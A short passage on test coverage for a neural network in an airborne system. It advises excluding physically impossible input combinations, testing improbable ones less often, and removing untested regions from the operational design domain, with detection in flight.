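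A team can therefore justifiably remove a physically impossible combination from the coverage requirement, provided the rule that excludes it is correct. If a combination is possible but improbable, it is better to test it less often than to leave it out. A team that does leave out a region that can occur should also remove that region from the ODD and give the system a way to recognise it in flight, because the test results will not show how the network behaves there.
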